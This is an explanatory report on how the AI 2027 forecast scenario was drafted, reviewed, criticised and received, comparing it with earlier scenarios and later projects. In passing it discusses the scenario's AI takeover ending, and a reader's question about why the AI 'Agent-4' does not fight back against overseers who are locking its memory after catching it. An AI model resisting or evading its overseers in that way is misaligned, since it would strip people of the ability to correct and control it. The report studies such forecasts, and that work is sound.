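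The authors' general defence is that a concrete story lets people find out where they disagree. On the scenario's front page, the AI Futures Project argues that specific predictions, and public objections to them, make it possible to see years later who was right. Roose, for example, agreed in his column that powerful AI is coming soon, but objected to one step of the takeoff forecast: he doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a less specific criticism that leaves the authors little to answer. He told Roose that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence.

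The story format drew some objections that a table of dates and probabilities could not have. In the slowdown ending, the committee locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share. The AI Futures Project reports that a reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back, since it knows how people might catch it and could see them discussing the evidence. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, which he had considered before publication. He had kept the scene because Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, and because the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed.

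The details were less useful when the team invited sceptics to bet. Most of the bets people offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, which the team could have asked in a single sentence. The team said it would prefer bets on what else would happen if the explosion did come in those years.

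## Review by more than a hundred outsiders

Before publication, the team asked many people outside the project to comment on drafts of AI 2027. Its accounts of how many people gave feedback differ. In the scenario's introduction, the AI Futures Project reports feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. In the credits, it says that "hundreds of people" reviewed the text. Kokotajlo, replying to a critic on a forum, put the number at about a hundred and said the reviewers came from companies, nonprofits, universities and government.

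The figures may count different things, since someone who reads a draft without commenting has arguably reviewed it but hasn't given feedback. About a hundred is the safer figure for people who commented, because two of the three accounts give it.

The credits name 79 reviewers who agreed to be thanked publicly. Kokotajlo has mentioned at least one other, the policy writer Dean Ball. According to Kokotajlo, Ball leaned towards accelerating AI, had until recently expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did, and liked the draft.

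The team circulated drafts as Google Docs. Habryka, who helped build the website and so wasn't a neutral observer, recalled comments from many dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, over many dozens of revisions. He called it the most intense review he had seen for any big writing project. When a reader asked whether anyone had raised titotal's main objections to the timelines model, he said he didn't know and would have to search the comments on about ten versions.

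A member of the team later answered that nobody had. Everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario also got the timelines forecast, but almost none of them seem to have looked at it. The team asked a few people to review it specifically, including some of FutureSearch's forecasters, but mainly wanted their estimates for its inputs and didn't ask what they thought of the model's structure. The same person said the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. So hardly any of the hundred or more reviewers had checked the document containing the errors that later moved the forecast by many months.

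The team doesn't appear to have said how many rounds of review it held or what it asked reviewers to look for. The Centre for Future Generations, a European policy research organisation with its own AI scenarios, gives a little more detail about its method. It convened an independent group of experts for structured feedback sessions and collected informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027.

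### The named reviewers

The credits don't give the reviewers' jobs, so the table groups reviewers by their publicly known work up to April 2025. Each person is in the first row that fits. The table leaves out anyone whose identity or job isn't clear from the name. For example, "Sam Bowman" could be a researcher at Anthropic or a British writer on economics.

| Work | Reviewers | Number |
|---|---|---|
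| OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, then or earlier | Steven Adler, Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell, Jun Shern Chan, Holden Karnofsky, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo, Jeffrey Wu | 9 |
| AI safety nonprofits and their funders | Aryan Bhatt, Malo Bourgon, Siméon Campos, Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Gretta Duleba, Lukas Finnveden, Ryan Greenblatt, Julian Hazell, Joseph Rogero, Buck Shlegeris | 11 |
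| Policy research organisations | Mauricio Baker, Tim Fist, Samuel Hammond, Helen Toner | 4 |
| University faculty, then or earlier | Yoshua Bengio, Anton Korinek, William MacAskill, Gary Marcus | 4 |
| Forecasting | Tolga Bilge, Nikola Jurkovic, Nuño Sempere | 3 |
| Software and writing | Nicky Case, Zvi Mowshowitz, Steve Newman, Andreas Stuhlmüller | 4 |

This identifies the backgrounds of 35 of the 79. Well-known people are easier to identify, so the other 44 may have a different mix of backgrounds. Of the 35, 20 had worked at a leading AI company or worked for an AI safety group or funder. Three of them, Bourgon, Duleba and Rogero, were at MIRI, Larsen's former employer. These reviewers were well qualified to judge whether the story's account of AI research and AI goals made sense, but many already took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously.

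Two of the 79 did more than comment. Jurkovic co-authored the timelines forecast, and Bilge was one of FutureSearch's forecasters.

Korinek is the only one of the 35 known mainly as an economist. Toner has studied China's AI policy and Fist works on chips, but none of the 35 is known mainly for work on robotics, manufacturing or electric power. This gap matters most for the later chapters, in which robot factories multiply. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader who works in hardware urged the team to bring in someone with a couple of decades' experience in the field. He argued that robotics would keep advancing "one physical prototype at a time" however fast language models improved. His objection is stronger for the robot factories of 2028 than for the research speed-up of 2027, which mostly uses data centres that OpenBrain already has.

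### Comments, thanks and endorsements

Being thanked in AI 2027's credits means only that a person commented on a draft and agreed to be named, not that they support the scenario. The authors could ignore any comment. An endorser recommends the work in public, though perhaps only some aspect of it. An independent forecaster supplies numbers that may contradict the authors' own, as FutureSearch's did on takeoff. Nobody outside the team could block publication of AI 2027 until the authors fixed a problem, as a journal editor can on a referee's advice.

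Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the world's most cited scientists, commented on the scenario and endorsed it. In a quotation in the AI Futures Project's introduction, he highly recommends reading it, adds that "nobody has a crystal ball", and says that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions and illustrate the possible impact of emerging risks. He doesn't say that he expects superhuman AI in 2027, or that either ending is likely.

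When a forum reader suggested that sceptics should vouch for such work before its release, Kokotajlo replied that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the claim that AGI is near, had read a draft and liked it. Marcus says in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that he read "a little piece of it in draft". He liked it at first because it drew attention to a real problem, and he still mostly approved of the authors' aim, but he calls the result a work of fiction and wishes people took it less seriously.

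Kokotajlo's statement may well have accurately reported what Marcus told him, but it was poor evidence that the scenario had survived a sceptic's scrutiny, because Marcus had seen so little of it. His essay makes objections that a fuller review might have raised. One is that AI 2027 never explains how OpenBrain gets from one agent to the next. Agent-2 improves by training on data that other AIs generate, which works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. Marcus doubts that it would work for questions such as how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy, where nobody can check the answers in advance. He also faults AI 2027 for ignoring the field's record of missed deadlines, such as the prediction in 2012 that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2017.

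These are useful objections. His estimate of the scenario's probability is much weaker. He gives eight necessary developments a 5% chance each, assumes that they are independent, and gets

0.05⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 26 billion. He doesn't derive the 5% from anything. The developments also aren't independent, since a company with excellent AI researchers is much more likely to solve the remaining technical problems. If each development had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the answer would be 17%. A reviewer who made this argument in the margin of a draft could have had an answer from the authors within a day, and both the essay and the scenario might have been better for it.

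### What the reviewers changed

Kokotajlo gave the best evidence of how review changed the text when a forum reader asked him why AI 2027 seemed ordinary compared with his 2021 essay. He guessed that two-thirds of the difference came from the reader having learned more about AI since 2021, and one-third from AI 2027 really being more cautious. He said it had its "sharp edges rounded off" because it underwent more scrutiny, had limited space and had several authors. The team deleted many subplots and many ideas that he liked.

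He didn't say which of the three causes removed which subplot, so readers can't tell whether a subplot was cut because a reviewer found it implausible or because it made a chapter too long. He also didn't name any forecast that the reviewers had changed. They may have corrected many small mistakes, but there seems to be no public example.

David Abecassis had a more visible effect. The AI Futures Project thanks him and Lisa Thiergart separately from the 79, for early ideas and feedback, and links to the alternate branch he wrote, which readers can compare with the authors' version. The authors either worked the other reviewers' suggestions into the text or dropped them, so readers can't see those separately.

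Lifland worried that improbable events would give critics something to attack, which is one reason to leave things out. The team had a similar, more explicit motive in Plan A, its 2026 scenario about how America could manage AI well. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the team moved its discussion of space out of the main text because it worried that "fancy Washington policymakers" would be put off by reading how an auction might divide up the galaxies. The material remains in an epilogue and a supplement, so the team evidently still believed it and changed only how the scenario would come across.

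### Smoothing and accuracy

Cutting details makes a scenario more likely to be true as written, because fewer claims could fail, but it doesn't make the remaining claims more accurate. Deleting a subplot about a scandal at DeepCent, for example, would leave the forecast of when superhuman AI arrives exactly as good as before.

Reviewers can improve the forecast itself if they know things that the authors don't. They can also help by having different biases, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel when somebody averages them. How much this helps depends on how similar the reviewers are. Suppose each one's estimate has a typical error of σ and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n estimates is then

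σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging the views of ten reviewers reduces the typical error to 32% of a single reviewer's, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers reduce it to 74% and a hundred only to 71%. If the reviewers share many assumptions about AI, the last ninety add very little, and the team would have gained more from a few people with quite different assumptions.

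The formula also makes the team's process look better than it was, because the authors read the comments and decided which to accept instead of averaging them. Authors in that position tend to accept a correction that changes a sentence more readily than one that requires rewriting a chapter. Whatever the reviewers thought about the date, the story kept 2027 even after Kokotajlo's own median had moved.

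Smoothing can also make a forecast worse. An idea that many readers find strange is more likely to be cut, and some strange ideas are correct. In 2007, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out possible rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists didn't yet understand them well enough to estimate their effect. Leaving them out was easy to defend, but it made the range too low, and the IPCC raised it in its next report. AI 2027 similarly leaves out improbable events, although most of those would have delayed AI.

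The review probably made AI 2027 somewhat more accurate about 2025 and 2026, because many of the reviewers knew the companies and the technology at first hand. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the months after Agent-3, so a comment that an event in those months seems too strange mostly reflects the reader's intuition. Smoothing out such events probably did more to make the story acceptable to readers than to make it accurate.

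### Reviews with a public record

Joe Carlsmith, one of the 79, had earlier put a long report on AI risk through a more open review. He wrote it in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and it examined whether AIs that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft and, where reviewers agreed, published their reviews with Carlsmith's responses. The reviewers included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nanda, as well as academic philosophers who were far more sceptical. Many reviewers gave their own probabilities, which ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

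Readers of those reviews can see how much informed people disagreed, at which step, and when and why Carlsmith rejected an objection. AI 2027's readers learn only who some of the reviewers were. The same format would have suited AI 2027 fairly well. The team could have asked each reviewer for a median date for the superhuman coder and a probability of an AI takeover, then published the answers in a table. Even anonymous answers would have shown whether the reviewers tended to agree with the authors' dates.

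The IPCC publishes far more, releasing reviewers' comments and the authors' responses with the finished report. Experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The authors must respond to every comment, if only with a line explaining why they reject it, and review editors check that they have taken the substantive ones into account. For the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments, an average of more than 300 each.

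Five people writing a scenario could not do this on the same scale, but the rule about responding would have been useful even if applied only to a few dozen of the most serious comments. Readers would not have learned why Kokotajlo kept the scene in which the committee locks Agent-4's memory if Wei Dai had not objected to it in public.

The two processes also differ in what they review. IPCC authors mostly assess published research, so a reviewer can point to a study they missed. Much of AI 2027 is conjecture about events that nobody has studied, so many disputes about it would have ended with two people stating different intuitions. Carlsmith's report is a closer comparison because it also argues about an unprecedented event. Its reviewers didn't have to agree for their reviews to be published.

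### The demand for peer review

Tyler Cowen complained that AI 2027 lacked peer review, and so did a climate researcher, the reader whom Kokotajlo had told about Marcus. The researcher pointed out that respected groups in climate science had produced disaster scenarios with much more outside checking. The researcher worried that frightening scenarios could harm people's mental health, and suggested that a sample of experts, including critics of short timelines, should have to vouch for the rigour of such work before its release. A milder suggestion was to publish experts' commentaries alongside it.

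Kokotajlo replied that he thought AI 2027 was far more rigorous than any other AI scenario, but that he didn't claim to have reviewed it more thoroughly than climate researchers review theirs. He doubted that approval from sceptics would reassure anxious readers, because it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. But he liked the idea of publishing critiques alongside the text and said the team might do some version of it in future.

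Another reader, a supporter of the project, wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that people outside the field have no obvious way to tell which claims about AI risk are credible, and that being right may not help a forecaster they have already dismissed as a crank. Kokotajlo answered that the team's first priority was to get the ideas right and that seeking prestige wasn't his comparative advantage. He pointed out that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, already lend prestige to the view that the risks are real. That supports the general view, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular date or model.

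A journal would have been a poor place for the scenario itself. Referees couldn't have checked whether the committee will vote 6–4, and a year's delay would have used up much of the period that the authors could forecast best. Journal review would have suited the timelines model better, because it has equations, code and data. Two referees told to test the model might have run it backwards and noticed the implausible result for 2022, though they might also have missed it, since referees often don't run code. But somebody would have had to read the document, which almost none of the reviewers did. The lack of journal review is therefore a weak criticism of the story but a stronger one of the model that people cited in support of its date.

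### Criticism, bets and bounties after publication

The AI Futures Project also offered to pay for review after publication. It promised $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds about an important forecast so much that they would have written a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Its three examples of a good enough alternative included *AI and Leviathan*, by Samuel Hammond, one of the 79. It also asked people who disagreed about a forecast to propose a bet.

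Some of the criticism came from people who had seen drafts. Steve Newman, a software engineer and another of the 79, published a post arguing that the takeoff forecast ignores Amdahl's law, a computing rule about how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If 1% of the work in AI research still goes at human speed, the whole can never go more than 100 times faster, however fast the rest becomes. The forecast requires about a century of human work to fit into roughly a year, so a single bottleneck that stayed slow would make it wrong.

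The AI Futures Project answered Newman by endorsing a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, who had also reviewed the drafts. Greenblatt argued that once AIs do every research task better than the best humans, no tasks remain that have to go at human speed. He thought the serious candidate for a bottleneck was the computing power needed for experiments. He guessed that much better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same chips more than 100 times as useful, but he based this on extending the difference between average and excellent human researchers far beyond the human range. His reply answers Newman's point about leftover human tasks but leaves the dispute about computing power open. Readers can infer little from the credits, since Newman and Greenblatt are thanked in the same list but disagreed about one of the forecast's central assumptions.

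Max Harms of MIRI published a section-by-section critique within a week of the launch. He was recommending the scenario to many people, but he doubted, among other things, that one American company would have a clear lead, that China would fall behind and that companies would keep their best models to themselves. The AI Futures Project called many of his points good and responded to a few. It argued, for instance, that even a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability during a fast takeoff.

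The team also replied to the technology writer Azeem Azhar, who had estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. The team pointed out that the computing power used to train the largest models grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, growth makes up for a 16% loss of computing power in about six weeks, so the reply seems right about the direct cost. It doesn't address the risk that tariffs cause a recession, which the team conceded might matter more.

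A few weeks after publication, the team had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI will reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 AI 2027 will have proved less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kulveit gets $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense only if he is at least 89% sure. The team member who wrote the announcement thought even these odds were "basically giving money away to Jan".

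Kulveit's bet comes closest to testing whether a heavily reviewed scenario is more accurate than one by a single author, but the comparison is imperfect because AI 2027 attempts a harder forecast. Kokotajlo said that it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as his essay looked in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the bet's possible judges, also reviewed the drafts of AI 2027.

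The AI Futures team doesn't appear to have published a list of the bounties it paid or who received them. Under the bounty terms, the coding error that titotal's test exposed should have earned at least $100. That is little for the time such an audit takes, so the people who did this work presumably had other reasons. By comparison, according to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the funder awarded $225,000 to six entries in a 2023 competition for ideas that might change its views on AI timelines and risk, an average of $37,500 each. The AI Futures team itself decides whether a critic has changed its mind, whereas the two bets have outside judges.

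Lifland told Filan in 2026 that some of the criticism had been good, but that the alternative scenarios people submitted were less exciting than the team had hoped. He was also disappointed that so few people had built on AI 2027, given how much attention it received.

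## Which steps were new

A step the AI 2027 team took could be new in three senses. It could be unprecedented, meaning nobody in any field had done it before. It could be new to dated AI scenarios, meaning people had done it elsewhere, such as in military planning, but never for a scenario of this kind. Or it could be new in scale or combination, meaning people had already done it for dated AI scenarios, but on a smaller scale or without the other steps.

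### Earlier dated AI scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, is the obvious comparison. The AI Futures Project lists three other past scenarios as good enough to have earned its $2,500 bounty. One is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond's series for the Foundation for American Innovation. Its third part covers 2024 to 2039 in four-year periods and ends with a chapter on 2040 and beyond. Another is Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, a three-part story that took one reader almost 90 minutes to read. The last is Joshua Clymer's "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years".

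| Work | Authors | Professional writer | Full redrafts | Exercises | Outside review | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | 1 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Written for a workshop with mutual critique | Borrows a compute forecast |
| *AI and Leviathan* | 1 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Borrows an AGI forecast |
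| *A History of the Future* | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Three people thanked for comments | Unknown |
| "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI 2027 | 5 | Scott Alexander | Several | About 25 | About 100 people | Five supplements, one with code |

"Unknown" means the answer isn't established, so Clymer's story can't count for or against AI 2027. "None mentioned" is only slightly stronger, because authors don't always describe how they worked. Other dated AI scenarios also appeared before 2025, such as the December 2022 blog post "The next decades might be wild". A step missing from all four of these works was therefore probably rare, but someone may well have done it before.

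### Drafting

Kokotajlo was already drafting one period at a time in 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote a history of 2023, and so on. He explained that most authors start with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. AI 2027 follows the same procedure with shorter periods, down to single months in 2027.

Some of the plot was old too. In a later comment on the essay, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his unfinished chapter on 2027, and that he expected the story to reach the singularity (runaway technological change driven by AI) between 2027 and 2029. His median for advanced AI was then about 2029. He added that his trends and models had predicted this outcome, and that the story was "flesh on those bones". The team may still have arrived at the race ending by asking what would happen next, as it says it did, but Kokotajlo, its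 lead author, had asked the same question four years earlier and got a similar answer.

Throwing away a complete draft is not new, since novelists often do it. It is impossible to say whether it was new for AI scenarios that give dates, because authors seldom mention the drafts they discard. The practice scenario is known only because Kokotajlo told people about it.

### The team and the professional writer

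Each of the four earlier scenarios has one author, so writing as a team was probably new to dated AI scenarios, though not to dated scenarios about war. In 1978 the retired British general Sir John Hackett published *The Third World War: August 1985*, which he wrote with a group of senior officers and advisers. The book describes a future war between NATO and the Soviet bloc as if historians were looking back on it. The group included the diplomat Sir Bernard Burrows and Norman Macrae, deputy editor of The Economist.

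Hackett's book is a close precedent for a group of specialists agreeing on one detailed future and giving it dates. It is a weaker precedent for Alexander's job, because Macrae seems to have been one contributor among several, whereas the AI 2027 team asked Alexander to rewrite a forecast that other people had made.

*Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a future war between the United States and China, is closer to that division of labour. P. W. Singer, a political scientist who studies warfare, wrote it with August Cole, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, but Cole was a full co-author from the start. Ghostwriting a politician's memoirs, a very old job, is a better comparison for the work of someone who only reworks other people's material.

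No earlier AI scenario is known to have used a professional writer. This difference is smaller than it seems, because Hammond and Laine both write blogs, and authors used to writing for the public do the forecasting and storytelling together. Rewriting becomes a separate step only when a team of forecasters wants someone else to write the prose.

### Exercises

Prussian officers were training with war games in the 1820s, so role-playing a future conflict is about two centuries old. People had already played through AI futures in Intelligence Rising, the strategy game that Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) describe. The AI 2027 team's new step was to run such games while writing a dated AI scenario and to draw on them for the text. None of the other four authors is known to have done this.

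The closest precedent in 2021 was the workshop for which Kokotajlo wrote his essay. It was a simpler, early version of both the tabletop exercises and the outside review. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) asked people to write plausible histories of the future, then read one another's and criticise the implausible parts. One sample criticism was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" In a tabletop exercise, the person playing the US government would take that action.

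The AI Futures Project doesn't claim to have invented this kind of testing. In its post on testing policies with scenarios, it compares the practice to generals planning an invasion, who should spell out which army lands where and how the enemy might respond.

### Research and models

Two of the earlier authors relied on other people's research. In 2021 Kokotajlo borrowed Ajeya Cotra's forecast of how quickly computing and algorithms would get cheaper, but he expected costs to fall about 50% faster in the near term and companies to be a little less willing to spend. Hammond took his 2029 date for AGI from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI. His estimate of how much data the world's sensors would generate in the 2030s came from a semiconductor industry plan.

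The AI 2027 team produced its own forecasts and published them, along with code for the timelines model. This appears to be new for AI scenarios that give dates, and it gave critics much more to examine. A reader of *AI and Leviathan* can look up Epoch AI's forecast but can't find out how Hammond got from AGI in 2029 to an overwhelmed court system a few years later.

One advantage of borrowing a forecast is that an author can't quietly change it to suit the plot. Hammond could choose which forecast to cite, but Epoch AI had made that forecast for its own reasons. Dean adjusted some of his own security estimates to fit the scenario.

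People outside AI had combined stories with models long before AI 2027. The oil company Shell has had a scenario team since around 1970. Under the planner Pierre Wack, it wrote stories in which oil became scarce and expensive, and presented them to managers before the 1973 price shock. The Centre for Future Generations, which studied several such projects before writing its own AI scenarios, describes Shell's 2025 energy scenarios as quantitative modelling presented through engaging narratives. It also cites the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, used in climate research, which pair stories about the world's development with modelled figures. Shell therefore had a standing scenario team and paired stories with calculations before AI 2027 did. But Shell's planners write several futures for managers to prepare for, whereas the AI 2027 team presented one main story as its best guess.

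*Ghost Fleet* supported its fiction with notes before AI 2027 did. Singer and Cole added hundreds of endnotes to the novel, mostly to show that its weapons and other technology already existed or were in development. Readers can check those claims, but the notes don't give a probability that the war will happen or calculate when it would. The AI 2027 team tried to do both for the arrival of the superhuman coder.

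### "Ability to show receipts"

When Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, he said the team was not the first to write a concrete AI scenario and named Laine and Clymer as predecessors. He claimed only that AI 2027 was "a step up in terms of detail and ability to show receipts", and he pointed readers to the research supplements.

He is probably right about the detail, at least for the critical period. AI 2027 has ten chapters on the first ten months of 2027. The 2021 essay has one chapter per year, and Hammond's periods are four years long. Laine's story is also very detailed, but it covers sixteen years.

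His point about receipts is stronger, and readers' comments on Laine's story show why receipts matter. In that story, AI companies know by 2027 how to train a model so that it either will or won't let people change its goals later. One reader thought this section was really important. Another asked whether Laine was just "handwavily" announcing that the problem had been solved. The first reader agreed that he was, and wanted to hear the reasoning behind it. AI 2027's readers could at least read the authors' reasoning in the supplement on AI goals.

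Readers can sometimes work out a receipt for themselves. Laine has robotic industry on Mars growing at a rate that would cover the planet by 2055. One reader tested this by supposing that it starts with one square mile and doubles every year. Mars has a surface of about 55 million square miles, and

log₂(55,000,000) ≈ 25.7,

so covering it takes about 26 years, which the reader thought reasonable for technology a bit better than today's. Few readers could do the same for a forecast as complicated as AI 2027's takeoff.

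The word "receipts" overstates the case for the date, because it implies a record made at the time of the decision, and the team had chosen 2027 before it finished the timelines supplement. Alexander's claim is fair if it means that the authors could show their reasons when asked. Most earlier authors couldn't, or at least hadn't written their reasons down.

### Review, and the steps in combination

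Outside review was new only in scale. Laine thanks three people for commenting on all three parts of his story, and the 2021 workshop included critique from other participants, whereas about a hundred people commented on AI 2027. Readers of the 2021 essay can trace a correction to the person who prompted it, which readers of AI 2027 cannot do. After Kokotajlo posted the essay, the researcher Katja Grace objected to his statement that most Americans would get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. He added a note that named her, gave her argument and conceded that he was unsure whether the share would be more than half.

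None of the steps was unprecedented, though the exercises, the published models and the professional writer were probably new to dated AI scenarios. The best case for AI 2027's originality is that it combined these steps, since none of the four earlier authors is known to have used more than two of the steps in the table, even counting borrowed forecasts and small reviews.

There is little evidence that the steps often improved one another, which would have made the combination worth more than its parts. Almost none of the reviewers looked at the timelines model, where they could have found mistakes. Players in the games could have shown that an event in the plot made no sense, but the team hasn't linked any event in the story to a particular game.

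### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presented five scenarios in July 2025, three months after AI 2027 was published. Work on it ran from August 2024 to April 2025, mostly at the same time as the work on AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among its outside experts, and Daan Juijn, one of its four authors, is on AI 2027's list of reviewers. Where the methods are alike, either project could have influenced the other, or both could have followed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which the Centre for Future Generations names as an inspiration.

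The authors started with parameters rather than a story. They listed 25 developments that could change important decisions about AI, then kept the nine that were most independent of one another. These include AI agents that can make AI research at least three times as fast, and an agreement on binding limits among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. The authors treated each development as either happening or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds.

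They then discarded worlds that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For instance, they ruled out worlds where the American and Chinese governments were in an all-out race but AI research wasn't automated, because they thought governments would not care enough about AI in that case. The four exclusions they describe would still leave 210 worlds. Unless they applied others, they did most of the narrowing by judgement, when they grouped the remaining worlds into about ten storylines. This procedure forces authors to consider combinations they might not have thought of, but their opinions still shape the result.

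Because the centre published its method, readers can also check it for mistakes. For example, a narrow American lead over China means less than one year in the list of parameters but at least one year in the explanation of a discarded combination. The centre discarded that combination because a narrow lead is incompatible with one company being a year ahead of everyone else, which only makes sense under the first definition.

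The authors wrote each story year by year. Stories that began the same way shared a text until an event separated them, much as AI 2027's two endings do. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and joined feedback sessions that November, and some sent further comments until April. The centre reports 20 experts, though its appendix names 18. It left out people who worked in industry and asked some specialists questions about their own fields, such as whether advanced AI could help someone develop a biological weapon.

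It also gives an example of a change the experts prompted. The authors had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the feedback suggested a long stand-off between cautious powers, so the authors wrote both endings.

The centre also used numbers differently. It says it based its estimates of training compute on the stories, to make the scenarios easier to compare. Compute for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest, with Dean's forecast for AI 2027 as a guide to the upper limit. The centre considered giving each scenario a probability but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about all five. Leaving out probabilities avoids the confusion over what the year in AI 2027's title meant, but it also means that nobody can later say how good the forecast was.

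### Europe 2031 and AI 2040

At least one later project also used a professional writer. *Europe 2031*, a two-branch scenario by Juijn, van Baarsen and five colleagues, credits the British science journalist Tom Chivers with copywriting and editing. Juijn knew how the AI 2027 team had worked and may have got the idea from them, but hiring an editor is common, so he may not have.

The AI 2027 team made its own follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in much the same way as the original. According to the July 2026 announcement, the team had spent most of its time on it for a year. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, so the authors changed the rule for deciding what happens next. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that America's leaders make only good choices in the story, while everyone else has to behave believably and may try to thwart them. The authors spent much of their time considering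 whether China would accept the agreement the plan depends on.

The research supplements grew from five to more than a dozen. They cover the details of the plan, such as how inspectors would find hidden chips. Lightcone took part again. One of its staff, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, wrote that he had worked on the project for many months and some of his colleagues for longer.

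*AI 2040* has six named authors: Larsen, Dean, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had been one of AI 2027's reviewers. Alexander, the professional writer on AI 2027, isn't listed, although the text includes some of his writing. He said that he had contributed somewhat less than to AI 2027, a difference "of degree rather than kind", and that staying off the list would let him discuss the plan more freely without causing the team trouble. The number of exercises and outside reviewers that contributed to AI 2040 is unknown.

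The team also found a way to cover alternatives with less work. Instead of a second full ending, AI 2040 has short scenarios for some rival plans. When a reader asked why one of these scenarios left out an important idea, the author replied that he had written them in less detail and ended them without a definite outcome.

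## What the process did for the scenario's credibility

The team's work on AI 2027 may have helped it attract readers, win the trust of informed people, or deserve that trust. These are separate effects, and the evidence for each is different. Visitor counts measure attention fairly well. Some informed readers have explained what they thought of the scenario and why. Whether it deserved their trust depends partly on how its predictions turned out, and by the end of November 2026 almost twenty months of the story could be checked against events.

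### Readership

The website had almost one million early visitors, and 166,000 people watched Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project. Team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, and appeared on shows as different as the New York Times' Hard Fork and Glenn Beck's.

Most visitors to the AI 2027 site probably read only a little of the scenario. The web traffic company Similarweb estimated that the average visit in October 2025 lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 700 words of a story that takes hours to read. Visits in the launch week may have been longer, and the average doesn't show the few people who read to the end. But many people with an opinion of AI 2027 must have got the story from a video, an interview or a news article.

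The most powerful known reader is JD Vance, the US vice president. In 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had "actually read the paper", though he hadn't listened to Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* still mentioned in July 2026 that Vance had read the paper.

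SE Gyges, the critic who thought the arms race had overshadowed the safety message, took that answer as proof that the scenario had failed to make policymakers take a pause seriously. Another forum reader replied that American policymakers had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was a good sign that Vance considered a pause at all. Nobody knows what Vance would have said if he hadn't read the scenario.

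The writer and the website probably did the most to attract readers to the scenario, but the rest of the process also helped advertise it. The AI Futures Project says in the third sentence of its front page that trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes informed the scenario. Manuel, who shared the scenario on the EA Forum, copied that sentence and called AI 2027 the "most well-researched report" he knew of on a plausible AGI risk scenario. Alexander relied more on the earlier successes. When he introduced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that someone who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 essay could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

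### Judgements by informed readers

Few of the experts who judged AI 2027 in public cited the process as a reason for their view. In his endorsement, Bengio praised the questions that such writing raises. Ali Farhadi told Kevin Roose that the forecast lacked scientific grounding, and also thought it ignored "the reality of how things are evolving in AI". In his published remarks, he didn't mention the supplements or say which claim he had in mind.

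Roose described the process in his column, which The Star republished, but he took the forecast seriously for other reasons. Some of Silicon Valley's largest companies were planning for a world beyond AGI, and some predictions that had once sounded crazy, such as machines passing the Turing test, had come true. He remained wary of forecasts of smooth progress without major obstacles.

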